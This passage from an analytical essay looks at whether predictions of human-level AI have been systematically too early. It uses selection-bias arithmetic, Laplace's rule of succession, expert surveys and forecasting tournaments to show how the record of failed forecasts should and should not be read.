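Horizons on Metaculus have changed even more. Sarma and colleagues report that the median for AGI was 50 years away in 2020 and less than ten by 2025. The median that Alexander quoted in early 2022 was thirty years away. Metaculus has several questions about AGI, and these figures may not all come from the same one. But a horizon that falls from 50 years to under ten passes through thirty on the way, and anyone who looked at that moment would have thought Platt's law held. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 post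 *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that discussion has since shifted to dates mostly between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

The collection has only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, so there is hardly anything to test for the 1970s and 1980s. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow expert systems. A 1982 *Fortune* article he quotes opens with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough. It ends with a prediction of "many more years of work" before computer thought rises "above the idiot level", but gives no number. Other forecasts from these years may exist that nobody has collected, but people who say that AI has always been twenty years away are guessing about roughly two decades.

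The earliest forecasts don't fit either. AI Impacts found a median horizon of thirty years in the corrected dataset, and all six forecasts from before 1980 were shorter than that. If early forecasters had drawn their horizons from the same spread as later ones, the chance of this would be:

(1 ÷ 2)⁶ ≈ 1.6%

The best evidence for a constant horizon comes from the same dataset. Forecasts from before and after 2000 have similar horizons, and the correlation between a forecast's year and its horizon is only 0.13. However, AI Impacts points out that most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another. They show that people who volunteered forecasts in the 1990s gave similar horizons to those who did so in the 2000s, and many of these people belonged to the same circle of futurists.

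### When a constant horizon is reasonable

Even if the joke were accurate and forecasters had said "twenty years" every year since 1956, they could have been perfectly consistent. The repetition alone would not show that they had learned nothing.

Imagine that human-level AI depends on a discovery that is equally likely to happen in any year, and call the yearly chance h. For the median wait to be twenty years, there must be an even chance of getting through twenty years without the discovery:

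(1 − h)²⁰ = 0.5, so h ≈ 3.4%

If the discovery hasn't happened after ten years, the chance for the next year is still 3.4 percent and the median wait is still twenty years. Similarly, the expected wait to roll a six is the same after any number of failures. A forecaster who believed this model should say "twenty years" in 1960, in 1980 and in 2000, and could honestly postpone the predicted date every year.

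The long wait would still count against the model. If no machine yet qualifies as human-level AI, seventy years have passed since the Dartmouth workshop. With a median wait of twenty years, the chance of that is:

0.5^(70 ÷ 20) ≈ 9%

That is unlikely but far from impossible, and it has to be compared with the alternatives. Suppose someone in 1956 had thought it equally likely that the yearly chance was 3.4 percent or 1 percent. At 1 percent, the chance of seventy years without AI is about 49 percent. By 2026 the probability of the more hopeful rate should therefore have fallen from 50 percent to:

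0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 15%

This person's median horizon would have been about 35 years in 1956 and 57 years in 2026. If the only news is that AI hasn't arrived, anyone who is unsure of the rate should give longer horizons as the years go by. To keep saying "twenty years", a forecaster needs either great confidence in the rate or evidence of progress that offsets the wait.

Sarma and colleagues describe a forecasting method that Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built around this kind of reasoning. It starts from Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. In the simplest version, after n failed attempts the chance that the next one succeeds is 1 ÷ (n + 2), and the median number of further attempts until a success is n + 1. If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt, there have been 70 failures, and the median wait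 is 71 more years.

The result depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Davidson also considered versions in which the number of attempts depends on the computation used in AI research. That computation has grown so quickly that a few recent years can contain more attempts than several early decades, and the next few years will contain more still. Depending on such choices, the method's central estimates range from the 2030s to the middle of the century. After the same seventy years without human-level AI, a forecaster who counts calendar years should therefore keep moving the predicted date later, while one who counts computation can reasonably move it earlier.

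## What a selected record can still show about forecasters

The same five failed forecasts can be strong evidence about a profession or no evidence at all, depending on how someone chose them. Suppose there are two large research fields, an optimistic one where 80 percent of experts expect human-level AI within twenty years and a cautious one where only 25 percent do. A historian gives us five forecasts from one of the fields, all predicting human-level AI within twenty years, and we must guess which field they came from.

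If the historian picked five experts at random, the chance that all five would expect AI within twenty years is:

optimistic field: 0.80⁵ ≈ 0.33

cautious field: 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001

Using the unrounded figures, the chance is about 336 times higher in the optimistic field. Someone who began with no idea which field it was should now be more than 99 percent sure that it was the optimistic one.

If the historian had instead searched for short forecasts that had failed, and stopped after finding five, the search would have succeeded in either field, because both contain far more than five people who expected AI within twenty years. The odds are therefore 1 to 1, and the five forecasts don't help us tell which field they came from. Their failure doesn't help either, because if AI did not arrive within the twenty years, every short forecast failed in both fields.

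The size of the field makes a small difference. If the cautious field had only twenty members, each with a 25 percent chance of holding a short view, it would contain at least five people with short views about 59 percent of the time. Finding five would then favor an optimistic field over a cautious one by about 1.7 to 1. Few people were building AI programs in 1960, so the familiar list may be slightly better evidence about them than it would be about a large profession.

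However, the four forecasts on the list came from only two forecasters, Simon and Minsky. Even if someone had drawn them at random, and both had clearly meant twenty years or less, the odds would be 3.2², or about 10 to 1. Minsky's "generation" was probably longer than twenty years. He also said in 1961 that he believed Simon shared his optimism, so their opinions were hardly independent.

### When long forecasts are only less likely to be listed

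Some writers do quote cautious forecasts, such as McCarthy's "five to 500 years". To allow for this, suppose that a short forecast is w times as likely as a long one to end up on a list. If a share p of experts hold short views, the share of short forecasts on the list will be about:

wp ÷ (wp + 1 − p)

In Michie's 1972 poll, 27 percent of the experts chose 20 years or less. If w is 10, a list that draws on those experts will look like this:

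(10 × 0.27) ÷ (10 × 0.27 + 0.73) = 2.70 ÷ 3.43 ≈ 79%

About a quarter of the experts would supply about four fifths of the list. The table gives the same calculation for other values of w. Its last column shows how strongly five short forecasts would favor the optimistic field of the two imagined earlier.

| w | Share of the list that is short, if 27% of experts hold short views | Odds in favor of the optimistic field |
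|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 336 to 1 |
| 2 | 43% | 54 to 1 |
| 5 | 65% | 8 to 1 |
| 10 | 79% | 3 to 1 |
| 100 | 97% | 1.1 to 1 |

If short forecasts were twice as likely to be selected as long ones (w = 2), five short forecasts would still be good evidence that the field was optimistic. They would be weak evidence at w = 10 and almost worthless at w = 100. A list of only failed forecasts of AI's arrival leaves out every forecast that hasn't expired, so its w is effectively infinite.

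These values of w are assumptions, because nobody has measured the preference for the familiar list. AI Impacts' comparison of surveys with public statements gives a rough bias in years, but it covers which forecasts people publish, not which ones later writers quote. The corrected MIRI dataset offers a hint about the size of w. All six of its forecasts from before 1980 had horizons under thirty years, compared with an estimated 24 of the 63 experts in Michie's poll. If w were about 13, there would be an even chance of all six having horizons that short. But the six could also be a fair sample of what experts thought in the early 1960s, in which case no preference is needed to explain them.

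### Prominent forecasts then and now

People can defend the list without premise 2, the claim that the failed forecasts represent what experts forecast. Most of the early dates that the public hears today come from the heads of AI companies, and they spread for much the same reasons as Simon's and Minsky's did: the speaker is famous and the claim is short and startling. Simon and Minsky led their field and knew its best programs well. Earlier bold dates from leading figures therefore look like the right comparison for judging new ones, whatever the median researcher thought at the time.

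I find no good answer to this in the evidence about selection.

Selection changes the mix of short and long forecasts that people remember, but every forecast made in 1960 that human-level AI would arrive within twenty years was wrong. A fairer sample of those forecasts would also contain only failures.

The weakness of this evidence is that those forecasts did not fail independently. If ten experts name 1980 and AI doesn't arrive by then, their ten failures amount to one observation. In 2026 the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions had 34 entries, of which 20 had expired, and most of those 20 were forecasts of human-level AI or something beyond it. By Laplace's rule, someone who treated the 20 as separate tests would give the next bold forecast a 1 in 22 chance of coming true, or about 5 percent. If they were counted instead as two long waits, one that began around 1960 and another that began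 in the 1990s, the chance would be 1 in 4. Neither figure deserves much trust, but the fivefold difference between them comes from how the same failures are counted.

The comparison also requires selecting forecasts the same way in both periods. Writers chose Simon's and Minsky's forecasts knowing that they had failed, whereas we hear today's headlines before anyone knows the outcome. A fair comparison would need a log of prominent forecasts, recorded as they appeared.

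AI Forecast Ledger comes closer to this than an archive of failures does. By September 2026, five of its eleven forecasts had been settled, and one of the five had come true, a prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the ledger's compilers added at least one forecast when they already knew its outcome, so one success in five is not a reliable success rate. In June 2026 they entered a 2016 prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, that the technology would do better than radiologists within five years.

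They also scored Hinton by whether demand for radiologists, or their number, had fallen. The number rose by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023. Either measure is a reasonable test of Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but a poor test of whether software had become better at reading scans. Choosing the test afterwards can therefore change whether a forecast is judged correct.

*AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario from 2025, is a better test of the defence because it included many predictions with numbers and dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own group's work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised their estimate to about 75 percent. At those rates, developments they expected to take a year would take 16 to 18 months. Progress in chess ran at 25 percent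 of the pace Simon predicted, taking 40 years instead of 10.

The writer Benjamin Todd reached a similar conclusion about the heads of AI companies in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He wrote that anyone who expected what these executives promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done well. Both results support discounting headline forecasts, but by less than Simon's record suggests. However, both come from short-range forecasts. The date for the boldest forecast in *AI 2027*, superintelligence by the end of 2027, had not yet arrived.

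The defence does not justify the same discount for surveys, because researchers don't have to be famous or quotable to answer a questionnaire. The natural comparison is with earlier surveys. The median expert in Michie's survey also gave too early a date. More recent surveys have a different record on smaller achievements. Asterisk compared the median dates in a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers with later events, and found six milestones that the researchers had expected too early and six that they had expected too late.

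The defence also doesn't support a claim about the whole profession. An official who hears a chief executive promise human-level AI in two years can reasonably recall Simon's failed prediction. But the official can't dismiss a survey median of 2047 by saying "experts always say that", because most of the researchers who voted at AI@50 in 2006 said more than fifty years or never.

### Adding back the cautious forecasts

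The forecasts missing from the familiar list mostly gave later dates. Nearly three quarters of the experts in Michie's poll chose 50 years or more. Adding these forecasts back makes the profession look less reckless, which weakens one reason for distrusting experts in general, but it gives no reason to think that human-level AI is near.

The same correction applies to the present, because if fame distorts our picture of opinion in 1960, we should expect it to distort our picture of opinion now. Suppose that 79 percent of the forecasts someone reads in the news have short horizons, and that journalists and readers favor short forecasts by a factor of 10 (w = 10). Applying the formula in reverse shows that only about 27 percent of experts hold such views. Correcting for this selection moves the typical expert's date later.

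The typical expert can be wrong. The experts in the 1972 poll who doubted that AI would arrive within twenty years were right, but a cautious majority could be too slow to notice a real change. To find out how often that happens, we need forecasts chosen without regard to whether they came true.

### Why old long-range forecasts are hard to score

In 2019, Muehlhauser noted that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdotes. People who think it can work cite forecasts that look prescient, and people who doubt it cite embarrassing failures. He searched for larger collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but found it difficult to learn much from them.

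Vague wording was one obstacle to judging the forecasts. A 1964 forecast, for example, put the arrival of a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. If the internet counts as this store, the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

Even precisely worded forecasts could be hard to score. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Researchers had to decide what counted as a city, then guess the number from two sources that lacked figures for that exact year.

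Few of the old forecasters put a number on their confidence, so their results may reveal little about skill even when a scorer can establish what happened. The difficulty of the questions also matters, since anyone can build a good record from safe predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. Muehlhauser wanted to compare experts with random guessing or with a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, but the old studies rarely made this possible.

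The forecasters often had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies went back to check them. He commissioned a team with unusually open methods to do a new study of long-range forecasts, but its results were also hard to learn from.

Tetlock's work on political experts avoided most of these problems. Because each question had a fixed set of possible answers, Tetlock knew how often random guessing would succeed. But when Tetlock published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Most questions in a later tournament looked only one to six months ahead. Researchers therefore know most about forecasts that cover much shorter periods than the ones in dispute.

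### What a fairer sample needs

To build a fair record, researchers have to define a group and ask all of its members or a random sample of them. Otherwise the record depends on who chose to speak. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues provide a good model in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Such surveys reduce this dependence but don't remove it, because most researchers don't respond. Asterisk reports response rates of 21 percent for the 2016 survey in the same series and 17 percent for the 2022 survey.

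The organisers also have to write the questions before anyone knows the answers, and keep them in later surveys. Grace and colleagues asked again about every task from the 2016 survey, including some that AI had arguably already managed. If they had dropped those tasks, later readers would have lost evidence about how well researchers keep up with their own field.

Predictions that something won't happen survive more easily when everyone states a probability. Someone who gives AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2043 also gives a 90 percent chance that it won't, so a collector who records one records the other. Probabilities also let a scorer distinguish a confident error from a cautious one. Grace and colleagues asked for three pairs of probabilities and years for each event, which roughly shows how a person's expectations are spread over time.

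Asking forecasters the same question in more than one way can show how firm their opinions are. Half of the survey's participants gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the others gave years for fixed probabilities. The two methods should produce similar answers, but the date with a 50 percent chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 34 years away by the first method and 17 by the second. Using only one form of the question could therefore have halved or doubled the horizon that readers took from the survey.

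Finally, someone has to score every question on a date set in advance, whether or not anything interesting happened. Otherwise, the scoring can happen when only early arrivals are possible, as it did when Asterisk checked the 2022 survey in 2023. The earliest median date for any milestone was 2024, so none could yet have arrived late. Nine had arrived earlier than the researchers expected, and eight of those fell outside the range that the researchers had been 90 percent sure of, which is a serious failure.

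### Forecasts that people fixed in advance

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each result fell within the range the forecasters had considered possible. If the forecasters had no bias, the results should have been spread evenly across those ranges. Prieto found no evidence of bias in either direction across the questions as a whole.

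Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The average hid these opposite errors and depended on the mix of questions, so including more benchmarks would have made the forecasters look too cautious. Some of the non-benchmark questions had little to do with AI, such as those about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

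Todd's October 2026 review found a clearer lean towards caution. Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. By September, the best score was 94 percent. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, about 28 years before that date.

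These errors are in the opposite direction from those on the familiar list, but the choice of questions matters here too. The Forecasting Research Institute writes the panel's questions, and its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round designed around the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Todd then chose which results to discuss and scored forecasts that included Todd's own. Todd also scored the forecasts for the end of 2026 too early for any of them to have proved too high. Todd says one of them, a prediction of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies, could still prove too high.

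A tournament from 2022 suggests that the caution was specific to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 38 of the 172 questions, all with known answers. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records on other subjects, gave only a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. But both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. By contrast, RAND's 1964 panels were too early in their predictions about AI, fusion and Moon bases.

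None of these results shows whose predicted date for human-level AI to believe. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the short-range questions did not differ consistently from those who did worse in their views about long-term risks. Epoch AI similarly found that, in the survey of forecasts for 2025, participants who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later.
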